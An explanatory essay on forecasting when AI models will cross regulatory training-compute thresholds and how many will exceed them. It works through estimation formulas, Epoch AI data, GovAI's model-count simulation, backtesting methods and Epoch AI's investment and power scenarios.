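# Forecasting when AI models will cross compute thresholds, and how to keep the forecasts sound when compute trends are uncertain

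## Compute thresholds and the arithmetic of forecasting a crossing

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI model. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large body of data, and post-training, the later stages that refine its behaviour and skills. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest models now take more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

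Some governments attach legal duties to models whose training compute passes a fixed level, called a compute threshold. These governments need to know in advance when models will reach the threshold and how many will. Forecasters usually estimate this by extending past growth, which has been about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. The calculation is simple, but developers keep most of its inputs secret, and growth may not continue as before.

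### Why regulators count operations

Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and that an outside party, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check it without learning how the model works. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Compute is linked to ability through scaling laws, which are measured regularities in which models with more training compute make better predictions.

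Heim and Koessler want a threshold to serve only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Safeguards should then be chosen by testing those models, since compute is too crude a guide to which safeguards they need. Some very large models pose little danger, and some small ones pose a good deal. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, add that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened as developers put more effort into later stages. They still prefer compute to the alternatives for the narrower purpose of finding the ten to twenty most advanced models.

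Two thresholds come up often. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and its developer must notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's SB 53 defines a general-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP as a "frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Two ways to estimate training compute

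One method works from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the words and fragments of words in its training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That makes six:

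training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and get 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that send each token through only part of the network, only the active parameters count. The formula also omits some of the computation that long texts require, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation.

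The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, a rate that people easily confuse with FLOP, which is a total. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100), might run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. It would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer xAI had a cluster of that size in Memphis by July 2024.

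Utilisation is the least certain term in this calculation. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, which puts the same cluster's total anywhere from 1.7 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer could also double its official total, with the same chips in the same hundred days, by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Chips typically run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever the precision.

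The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two when the details are public, but often they aren't. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database most forecasts draw on, therefore grades its own estimates. *Estimation*, the guide to that database, gives a 90% range for each grade: a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Where a developer reveals almost nothing, the institute may infer compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 more that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out.

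Researchers and regulators also differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds around 1%. A year later, Erben and colleagues estimated the post-training share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer throws away. But it excludes failed experiments and the training of a large "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one. Two models of similar ability can therefore have quite different official totals, so a forecaster has to know what a given law counts.

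### Three questions that sound alike

The question "When will AI reach 10^28 FLOP?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may be wrong for the others.

A crossing can mean the date on which the first model reaches the threshold, which depends only on the largest training run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), asks its forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The question is resolved by the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise by Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence grade. The forecasters may therefore be predicting an estimate that could be off by a factor of 31.

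Forecasting a crossing can also mean estimating how many models will be above the threshold by some date, which matters more to an agency that has to hire staff to examine them. That number depends on the size of the largest run, how many developers there are, and how far they trail the leader. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found few models at the leading edge at any time, but once one model had reached a given scale, others followed at an increasing rate. They counted 21 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The number also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), treats DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built from as one, because they share a single pre-training run. A law that counted every released variant would produce a higher count.

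The question can also be when models will gain a particular dangerous ability. Better algorithms lower the compute that any fixed ability requires, so a model can gain a dangerous ability without crossing a threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

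The answers can even move in opposite directions. If the leading developer stops enlarging its training runs, the first crossing of the next level is delayed indefinitely, but the number of models above the current level keeps growing as rivals catch up, and abilities keep improving as long as algorithms do.

### The crossing formula

For the date of the first crossing, let C be the training compute of the largest run so far, g the factor by which the largest run grows each year, and T the threshold. After t years the largest run has reached C × g^t. Setting this equal to T and taking logarithms gives

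t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

The top of the fraction measures how far away the threshold is, and the bottom how fast the frontier approaches it.

For C, we can use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in the institute's *Trends in AI* (2026). *Trends in AI* also estimates g at roughly 5, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The growth comes from using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. With a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, T/C is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3.

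| Yearly growth | Years to 10^28 FLOP | Date, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025 | Shift in the date if C is wrong by a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 1.7 | March 2027 | 7 months |
| 5x | 1.9 | May 2027 | 8 months |
| 4x | 2.2 | September 2027 | 10 months |
| 2x | 4.3 | November 2029 | 19 months |

The time to the crossing starts on the date of the training run that supplies C. Starting it on the day of the forecast is an easy mistake, and if the largest known run is a year old, it makes the predicted crossing date a year too late.

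The last column follows from the same formula. If the true value of C is k times the estimate, the crossing comes ln(k)/ln(g) years earlier, and if it is k times smaller, the crossing comes later by the same amount. At 5x growth, a threefold error moves the date by 1.10/1.61 = 0.68 years, or a little over eight months. Three is a reasonable factor to test because it is the limit of Epoch AI's best grade. A "likely" estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would move the date by seventeen months.

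T has dropped out, so an error in the starting point shifts the date by the same number of months whether the threshold is near or far. An error in the growth rate shifts it more the further away the threshold is. For 10^27 FLOP, only a doubling away from Grok 4, growth of 4x and 6x gives dates about six weeks apart. A threefold error in C moves the date by about eight months, and if the true figure for Grok 4 were three times the estimate, the crossing would already have happened. For 10^30 FLOP, the two growth rates give dates fifteen months apart, while the threefold error still moves the date by about eight months. Forecasters should therefore concentrate on pinning down the current largest run when the threshold is near, and on the growth rate when it is distant.

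The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the largest training run grows in jumps. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing 4x a year. The largest model then on record was Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there reaches 10^26 in June 2024. The first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, about eight months late. The delay doesn't show that growth had slowed, because Epoch AI estimates Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the roughly 2.6 × 10^26 that the 4x curve gives for that month. The curve underestimated Grok-3's compute but still gave too early a crossing date, because no one released a model above the threshold in between. A forecast of the first crossing can be wrong in this way even when the growth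 rate is right.

### Measurement, parameters and structure

The inputs can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Measurement uncertainty is uncertainty about past training runs, such as how much compute Grok 4 took or whether some developer has finished a larger run without announcing it. Most of it would disappear if developers disclosed their training compute. The Commission asks them for estimates accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size moves a crossing date by only two months if compute grows 5x a year.

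Parameter uncertainty is about the value of g, assuming that growth really is a steady exponential. The familiar 5x is one of several defensible figures. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1x a year for all notable models since 2010, and 5.0x a year for the ten largest language models at any time since mid-2020, with a 90% interval from 3.1x to 7.3x. Under the formula, that interval gives a wait of 1.5 to 2.6 years for 10^28. A shorter window makes the range much wider. For notable models after February 2022, the central estimate was 4.4x, but the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, which gives a wait of 1.2 to 7.4 years. Forecasters therefore have to trade precision against recency, because a window long enough to give a narrow interval may also give an outdated rate.

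Structural uncertainty is about whether steady exponential growth is the right model. The same analysis fitted several curves to the ten largest models of any kind. A single exponential gave growth of 5.3x a year. A line with a kink fitted better and put recent growth at 3.3x, while a line with a sudden jump put it at 4.4x. At those rates, reaching 10^28 would take 1.8, 2.5 and 2.0 years respectively, even though all three estimates use the same data. Much of the kink came from two 2017 game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Without them, the kinked line gives recent growth of 4.2x.

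Those disagreements are about the past, but the more serious risk is that whatever produced the trend will stop. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows by 5x a year, it has to use twice the share of new chips each year or run for longer, and neither can go on indefinitely. If its growth slowed to the pace of chip sales, the wait for 10^28 would be 3.3 years. An interval of 4x to 6x doesn't account for this risk, because it describes how well past data pin down the growth rate *if the same process continues*. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval without reducing the risk.

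A forecast is robust if it remains useful for a particular decision under all three kinds of uncertainty. It doesn't need to give a precise date, which is often impossible. If compute grows 6x a year and the starting estimate is three times too low, the first 10^28 run comes about one year after Grok 4. If compute grows 2x a year and the starting estimate is three times too high, it comes almost six years after. A statute that set May 2027 as the start of an agency's inspection powers would therefore rely on a single date in a range almost five years wide. If the statute instead required developers to give notice before any run above 10^28, the agency could use the same forecast to judge how soon it might need inspectors, and the rule would still work whether the crossing came in the first year or the sixth.

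## The GovAI forecast: simulating how many models will pass each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is the first detailed forecast of how many models will pass a threshold, rather than when the first one will. Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The forecast covers foundation models, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks, and gives these totals for the end of 2028.

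| Threshold | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 | 81 | 148 |

The first row is for the European Union's threshold, and the second is for the level at which a US export rule, since withdrawn, would have made a model "controlled". Each row gives a 90% prediction interval, so Kumar and Manning see a 5% chance of fewer than 45 models above 10^26 and a 5% chance of more than 148.

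### From total compute to a number of models

The forecast starts from all the compute that goes into AI in a year. Kumar and Manning had two estimates of how fast this total will grow. The lower one, 3.4x a year, comes from the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The higher one, 6.3x, extrapolates past growth. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one:

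0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

To represent uncertainty about this rate, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The forecast then assigns 40% of total compute, falling to 30% in later years, to training models that developers release. The rest goes to other uses, such as experiments and serving customers. The largest run each year uses between 5% and 50% of that training compute.

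The remaining step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Kumar and Manning do this using a pattern in past data. If we plot the share of compute that goes to models below a given size against that size, on logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line. They call the line's slope the allocation gradient and let it vary between 0.9 and 1.1.

The easiest case to follow is a gradient of exactly 1. Models up to a tenth of the size of the largest run then receive a tenth of the total compute, and models up to a hundredth of its size receive a hundredth. So 90% of the compute goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, and 9% goes to models in the next order of magnitude down. Each of those smaller models needs only a tenth as much compute, so the 9% trains as many models as the 90% does, and every further order of magnitude down also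 contains the same number of models.

Kumar and Manning don't know the true growth rate, largest-run share or gradient, so they use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each uncertain input, work through the steps above, and count how many models exceed each threshold. They do this 1,000 times. When the 1,000 counts for a threshold are sorted from lowest to highest, the 50th is roughly the 5th percentile, the middle is the median, and the 50th from the top is roughly the 95th percentile.

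A thousand runs are enough, because the simulated 5th percentile typically falls between about the 4th and 6th percentiles of the distribution that the assumptions imply. More runs would reduce this sampling error but would not correct a wrong assumption, such as a wrong range for the largest-run share.

### Why the count speeds up while its growth factor falls

With a gradient of 1, the whole calculation reduces to a short formula. Let s be the largest run's share of training compute, L the size of that run and T the threshold. The number of new models above the threshold in a year is then approximately

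N ≈ (2.3 / s) × log10(L/T)

The logarithm is the number of orders of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run, and 2.3/s is the number of models in each, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. For their forecast, Kumar and Manning draw s from a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the middle of the range from 5% to 50% is about 16%, which gives 14.6 models per order of magnitude.

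At growth of 4.1x a year, the largest run increases by 0.61 orders of magnitude annually, so about nine more new models pass a fixed threshold each year than the year before. The yearly number rises linearly, and the running total grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially. In a workshop version of the paper, Kumar and Manning also describe their results as superlinear but subexponential growth.

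The table below shows the calculation with every input fixed at its middle value. The largest training run in 2025 is assumed to be 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a value chosen so that the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP matches Kumar and Manning's median for 2028. The count for 10^25 FLOP also includes the roughly 20 models on Epoch AI's list released before 2025.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | Growth of that total | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^27 |
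|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7 | 7 | – | 42 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 16 | 23 | 3.3x | 72 | 1 |
| 2027 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 25 | 48 | 2.1x | 111 | 12 |
| 2028 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 34 | 81 | 1.7x | 160 | 31 |

This simplified version gives 160 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, close to the simulation's median of 165, so it seems to capture most of what drives the full forecast. It also explains why the growth factor for the total above 10^26 falls from 3.3 to 1.7 even though yearly additions rise from 16 in 2026 to 34 in 2028. The total grows faster than the additions do. Assuming that the total would keep tripling every year would give about 190 models above 10^26 by 2028, more than twice as many as the table shows.

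The column of new models may matter more to an agency than the total, because each new model needs to be examined. On these numbers, almost five times as many new models would exceed 10^26 in 2028 as in 2025.

Because L, the size of the largest run, is inside a logarithm, errors in it have little effect on the count. Starting from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would add about three models a year. Lowering the share of compute for released models from 40% to 30% shrinks the largest run by a quarter, which removes about two models a year. A threefold error in the starting point, which moved a crossing date by eight months in the previous section, changes the yearly count here by seven. That is a large change for 2025 but only a fifth of the yearly count in 2028.

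The largest-run share has a much stronger effect, because it appears outside the logarithm as well as inside L. If total training compute grows as in the table but the largest run takes 5% of it every year, the largest run is smaller, but many more models come close to it in size, and the total above 10^26 reaches about 166 by the end of 2028. If the largest run takes 50% every year, the total is about 35. Varying only the growth rate, within its noise of roughly 3.3x to 4.9x, moves the total between 73 and 88. Most of the width of the published interval, from 45 to 148, must therefore come from uncertainty about how concentrated AI training will be, and better data on compute growth would narrow the interval very little.

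### Thresholds that move with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date. This frontier-relative threshold rises whenever someone trains a larger model. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models each year from 2025 to 2028. Over the same period, the yearly number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP grows almost fivefold in the simplified version.

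For an agency with a fixed budget this looks very attractive, but the stability follows directly from the assumptions. When the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, log10(L/T) is always 1, and the formula becomes

N ≈ 2.3 / s

The formula doesn't include the growth rate, so the expected number of models is the same whether compute grows by 2x or 10x a year. With s at 16%, it gives 14.6 models, within Kumar and Manning's range. This close to the frontier, moving the gradient from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the answer by less than one model. The median stays level because Kumar and Manning assume no trend in the largest-run share. The forecast is therefore some evidence that frontier-relative counts don't depend much on how fast compute grows, but it is not evidence that the industry will stay as concentrated as it is.

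Even when the median is steady, the number of models in any one year can be very uncertain. The formula gives 46 models within an order of magnitude of the frontier if the largest-run share is 5%, and five if it is 50%. An agency that hired enough staff for 15 models could have far too many if a few developers pulled far ahead, or far too few if many caught up.

The historical record suggests that 15 may be too high. Using nearly the same definition, Epoch AI counted the notable models each year that had more than 10% of the compute of the largest run, and found a median of only three since 2010. The number has tended to rise, though the trend is weak. Some of the gap may come from models missing from Epoch AI's data, but its researchers are least likely to miss models this close to the frontier.

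### What 24 hits out of 24 can show

Kumar and Manning checked their method by producing 90% intervals for 2020 to 2023 and comparing them with the actual counts. All 24 actual values fell inside the intervals. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that couldn't reproduce the recent past would be of little use for 2028, but it provides much less evidence about whether 90% of future values will fall inside the intervals.

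The main problem is that the model was fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, so the years in the test had already helped to set its inputs. Statisticians call this an in-sample test. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster fits the model to data up to some date and then compares its predictions with later data.

*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes neural networks that Chatfield and a colleague fitted to a well-known series of airline data. The networks' errors on new data were typically about twice as large as their errors on the data used for fitting. The ratio was even worse for the more complicated networks, which fitted the past better but predicted the future less well. Chatfield explains that a forecaster who searches for the best-fitting model will pick up some of the chance patterns in the data, and then usually calculates intervals as if that model were known to be true.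 The underlying process may also change after the data end.

Even for routine business and economic series, intervals tend to be too narrow for these reasons. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that intervals meant to contain 95% of new values contained only 71% to 87% of them when produced by exponential smoothing, a common family of methods that puts more weight on recent observations.

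The perfect score is also weak evidence that the intervals were well calibrated. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the 24 results were independent, we would expect two or three misses, and the chance of none would be 0.9^24, or about 8%. A perfect score would then suggest that the intervals were somewhat too wide for those years. But the results can't be independent, because a year with an unusually large number of models above one level will usually have many above the next level too. In the extreme case, where a year's intervals either all contain the true values or all miss them, there are only four separate tests. Intervals with a true coverage of 90% would pass all four 66% of the time, and intervals with a true coverage of only 70% would still pass them 24% of the time.

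Some hits may also be too easy. No model had reached 10^25 FLOP before GPT-4 in 2023, so any interval for that threshold that starts at zero must contain the true count for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

Kumar and Manning backtested a slightly different version of the model from the one they used to forecast. In the backtest, they drew the largest run's share from a uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely. In the forecast, they drew it from a lognormal distribution, which favours low values. If both use the range from 5% to 50%, the typical share is about 28% in the backtest and 16% in the forecast. By the formula above, the first share gives eight models within an order of magnitude of the frontier and the second gives fifteen. The count depends more on this share than on anything else, so a good backtest result doesn't automatically carry over to the version used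 to forecast.

### What a proper backtest would need

A better test would estimate the growth rate, the largest-run share and the gradient using only data through the end of 2020, then publish intervals for 2021 to 2023. Chatfield describes a similar procedure from 1971, in which two researchers fitted a model to the first part of a series on the number of telephone lines, predicted the second part, and then repeated the exercise with one more observation in the first part. They built their intervals from the resulting forecast errors, with promising results.

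Tashman (2000) recommends the same approach for testing any forecasting method on a single series. The forecaster should move the cut-off date forward through the data, re-estimate the forecasting model at every step, and use several test periods. For counts of AI models, this would guard against a lucky choice of year, because a cut-off just before a burst of large language models is a much harder test than one just after it.

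The test should also match the model's intended use, which is to forecast 2028 from data that end in 2023. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, argues that forecasters should evaluate a method in the situation for which it is meant, set the criteria for success beforehand, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. To test the model five years ahead with the same data set, Kumar and Manning would have had to fit it to 2017 and 2018 alone and predict 2023. Two years are far too few to estimate a trend and its variability, so they would need data from before 2017.

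A simpler alternative is to fit a straight line to the yearly number of new models. The simulation implies that this number grows by about the same amount each year, so a straight line might predict the median nearly as well. The simulation would then be worth using only if it gave better intervals or showed how the count changes when an assumption does.

Intervals need a separate test. A useful interval is as narrow as it can be while still containing the stated share of outcomes, in turbulent periods as well as quiet ones. An interval from zero to a thousand models would never miss, but it would be too wide to be useful. An overall hit rate can hide failures in turbulent periods. For example, a 90% interval might contain the outcome in nine ordinary years and miss it in the year when developers change how they train models. Its hit rate would be exactly 90%, even though it failed when an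 agency most needed it. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) provides a framework for checking whether intervals are reliable in both kinds of period.

Epoch AI has tested its projection out of sample. Its researchers fitted a model to data through 2022 and predicted how many new notable models would appear in 2024 at each of the four highest compute levels. The predictions were off by five models on average. With data only through 2019, the average error was 8.5 models, which is encouraging given that the data predate GPT-3. However, the test extrapolated training compute directly, whereas the actual projection builds it up from investment and hardware. The researchers also report errors for the central prediction, so we can't tell whether the intervals were the right width.

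It would also be best to use the data as they stood at the cut-off date. Epoch AI's database includes a model if it is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, better than its predecessors on some test or historically important. A paper can take years to collect enough citations, so today's list for 2020 includes models that were not on it in 2020. Less prominent models may also take months to appear, according to a guide to the database. In the current data, the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. In a copy of the database from a year earlier, the decline starts sooner, so at least part of it comes from late reporting.

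One input, the 3.4x growth rate, can't be backtested because it comes from a forecast made in 2025, and nobody can know what weight Kumar and Manning would have given to a similar forecast in 2019. Institutions with a long record of predictions can also judge such choices by looking at their past errors. *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts (2012)*, a study by Australia's central bank, compares ranges built from past forecast errors with ranges produced by a model. According to the study, model-based ranges are attractive when the structure of the economy has changed substantially, but they can be unrealistic, with bias in either direction. Forecasters of model counts had no past errors to learn from in 2025, so they had to rely on a model for the time being.

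### What the intervals leave out

Averaging two conflicting estimates can produce an interval that hides the disagreement between them. Kumar and Manning had two estimates of the growth rate, 3.4x and 6.3x. They took a weighted average and then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, 90% of the simulated growth rates lie between about 3.3x and 4.9x. The 6.3x estimate is more than four standard deviations above the average, so almost no simulated run comes near it, even though Kumar and Manning gave it a quarter of the weight.

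They could have treated the weights as probabilities instead, with three quarters of the runs using growth rates around 3.4x and one quarter using rates around 6.3x. The average would have been the same, but the fast case would have remained in the results. The choice of three to one is a judgement that other forecasters could reasonably make differently, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it. In the simplified version, starting from the same largest run in 2025, the totals by the end of 2028 are:

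| Yearly growth | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4x (all weight on the lower estimate) | 153 | 74 | 24 |
| 4.1x (three to one) | 160 | 81 | 31 |
| 6.3x (all weight on the higher estimate) | 176 | 98 | 47 |

The weighting matters little for the two lower thresholds, where the published intervals easily contain the result at either extreme. At 10^27 FLOP, moving all the weight from one estimate to the other doubles the number of models. The count depends more on how fast the frontier moves when a threshold is closer to the frontier, so a government considering a high threshold should ask for a separate forecast at each growth rate.

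Chatfield gives an example from economics of what can happen when forecasters ignore such disagreements. A statistician compared the 1990 oil prices predicted by ten models that economists had proposed, all fitted with data up to 1980. The models often gave very different intervals, and none of the intervals contained the actual price. He calculated that only about 20% of the total uncertainty would remain after choosing a model, yet analysts normally report only that part. Much of the rest came from the choice between models. Choosing between Kumar and Manning's two growth rates is a smaller version of the same problem.

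If a simulation draws a new largest-run share for each year, a year with a dominant developer tends to be followed by a more typical one, and over four years the extremes partly cancel. In reality concentration may persist, because a company with by far the largest cluster will probably still have it the next year. Holding the share at 5% throughout gave a total of 166 models above 10^26, and holding it at 50% gave 35, both outside the published interval. These cases are too extreme to replace the interval, but persistent concentration would make the true uncertainty wider than it appears with independent yearly draws.

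A forecast fitted to notable models predicts the number of notable models, while a law usually applies to every model above its threshold. The two numbers are almost the same near the frontier, since a very expensive model attracts attention whatever its quality, but the gap grows at lower levels of compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific estimate of their training compute. Two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, a count of notable models with known compute may therefore be only a quarter of the true number, or less.

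In 2025, 10^25 FLOP was about one and a half orders of magnitude below the largest run, so the problem was modest. In the simplified version, it is more than three orders of magnitude below by 2028. Varying the gradient between 0.9 and 1.1 doesn't account for all the models that could be missing. Even at 0.9, the simulation has only about 80% more models at a thousandth of the largest run's size than at a gradient of 1, while including the missing models could quadruple the number. The 95th percentile of 306 models above 10^25 FLOP is therefore an upper limit for models that researchers notice and measure. An agency planning for 2028 should expect that the number of models legally above the threshold could be several times higher, most of them small by the standards of the time and from developers it may never have heard of.

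## The Epoch AI projection: three scenarios and a test of which assumptions matter

Kumar and Manning started from all the compute that goes into AI and divided it among models. In its May 2025 projection, Epoch AI instead estimated the size of the largest training run each year, then how many other models there would be and how far they would trail the largest. It gave three scenarios rather than a single interval, with totals of 61, 235 or 528 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030.

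### From a budget to a number of models

The projection has six inputs. Three of them give the compute of the largest run:

largest run = investment × price-performance × duration

Investment is the purchase cost of the computing cluster, including servers and networking. Price-performance is the speed the cluster achieves in practice per dollar, and duration is how long the run lasts. In early 2025 a leading cluster cost about $3 billion. At roughly $36,000 per H100 chip, including its share of the servers and networking, that buys 83,000 chips. If each performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days, the run takes 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok-3. The researchers expect price-performance to grow by about 30% a year and duration by about 13%.

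The other three inputs determine how many models are projected to exceed each threshold, given the compute of the largest run. They are the number of notable models released each year, the number of those near the frontier (with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute), and the distribution of past models' compute relative to the largest run of their time. The researchers take this distribution since 2010, adjust its upper end until it contains the chosen number of near-frontier models, and draw each year's models from it at random. They then count the draws above each threshold.

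The three scenarios differ in investment, the yearly number of models and the number near the frontier. The other inputs have the same probability distributions in all three, so each scenario has its own 80% interval.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
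| Of these, near the frontier | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025 and then stop building larger ones, perhaps because the resulting models disappoint. In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and dozens of models stay close to the leader. The median total reaches 80 about a year earlier than Kumar and Manning's.

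The median scenario follows the historical trend less closely than Epoch AI's description suggests. Epoch AI describes investment as growing at its historical 3x a year until 2030, from $3 billion at the start of 2025. That would give about $730 billion after five years, but the scenario's $200 billion implies growth of only 2.3x a year. Combined with the stated growth in price-performance and duration, this slower growth makes the largest run grow by about 3.4x a year. Epoch AI quotes 4.6x, which would make the largest run of 2030 more than four times bigger.

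### Would there be enough electricity?

The $200 billion and the $1 trillion are revised figures. Each scenario specifies only the cost of the largest cluster, but training the other models also takes hardware. In the median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run. To check whether the world could supply this, the researchers added up the FLOP of every model projected for a given year and calculated how many of the best available chips would be needed to perform them within that year. They then multiplied the number of chips by the power each one needs.

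Epoch AI's first median and aggressive scenarios needed more power in 2030 than it found credible, so it cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. After the cuts, training needs around 50 gigawatts (GW) in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Projections of total AI power demand in 2030, including serving customers, centred on about 100 GW.

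Half of all AI power is a large share to use for training notable models. At the 30% share that Kumar and Manning assume for later years, the median scenario would need 167 GW of AI power in total. The check also understates the power needed, because it assumes that training chips run all year without a break.

The aggressive scenario is much harder to defend. Epoch AI calls it plausible but unlikely, and cites a RAND report whose highest forecast of total demand is also around 700 GW. But the same appendix gives the range of RAND's forecasts as 45 to 327 GW. If 327 GW is the right ceiling, training alone would need twice as much power as the highest forecast of total demand, even in the revised scenario.

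The cuts themselves change the results very little. If the largest run grows by 4.6x a year, spending a third less delays a run of a given size by about three months, and spending half as much delays it by about five.

Later evidence makes the median scenario more plausible. The check started from an estimate of 11 GW of AI data-centre capacity in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. The two estimates use different methods, so capacity didn't necessarily triple in a year. But growing from 30 GW to 100 GW in five years would require an increase of only 27% a year.

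In a newer forecast, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest single training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW each. Data centres typically cost about $30 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI, so $200 billion buys roughly 7 GW, well inside that range. A trillion dollars buys 33 GW, about twice the upper end.

The conservative scenario already looks too low on investment. Epoch AI reports that the data centre Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had $35 billion in capital costs by September 2026. That is more than the scenario's largest cluster costs in 2030. But the sum probably includes buildings, and a company can own a huge data centre without using all of it for one training run. IT之家 reported that most of Anthropic's own models in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so they would not add to the count.

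### Which inputs move the count

The researchers ran a sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs deserved the most attention. They moved each of the six inputs in turn from its lowest value to its highest, held the other five constant, and recorded how much the number of models above 10^26 FLOP changed.

The number of models near the frontier matters a great deal in the first years. The largest run of early 2025 was only about five times the threshold, so any model above 10^26 was within a factor of ten of the leader. By 2030 it hardly matters, because the largest run in the median scenario is more than a thousand times the threshold. The projection keeps the total number of models fixed, so if only 3 models are near the frontier that year instead of 11, the other 8 use less compute, but nearly all of them are still far above 10^26.

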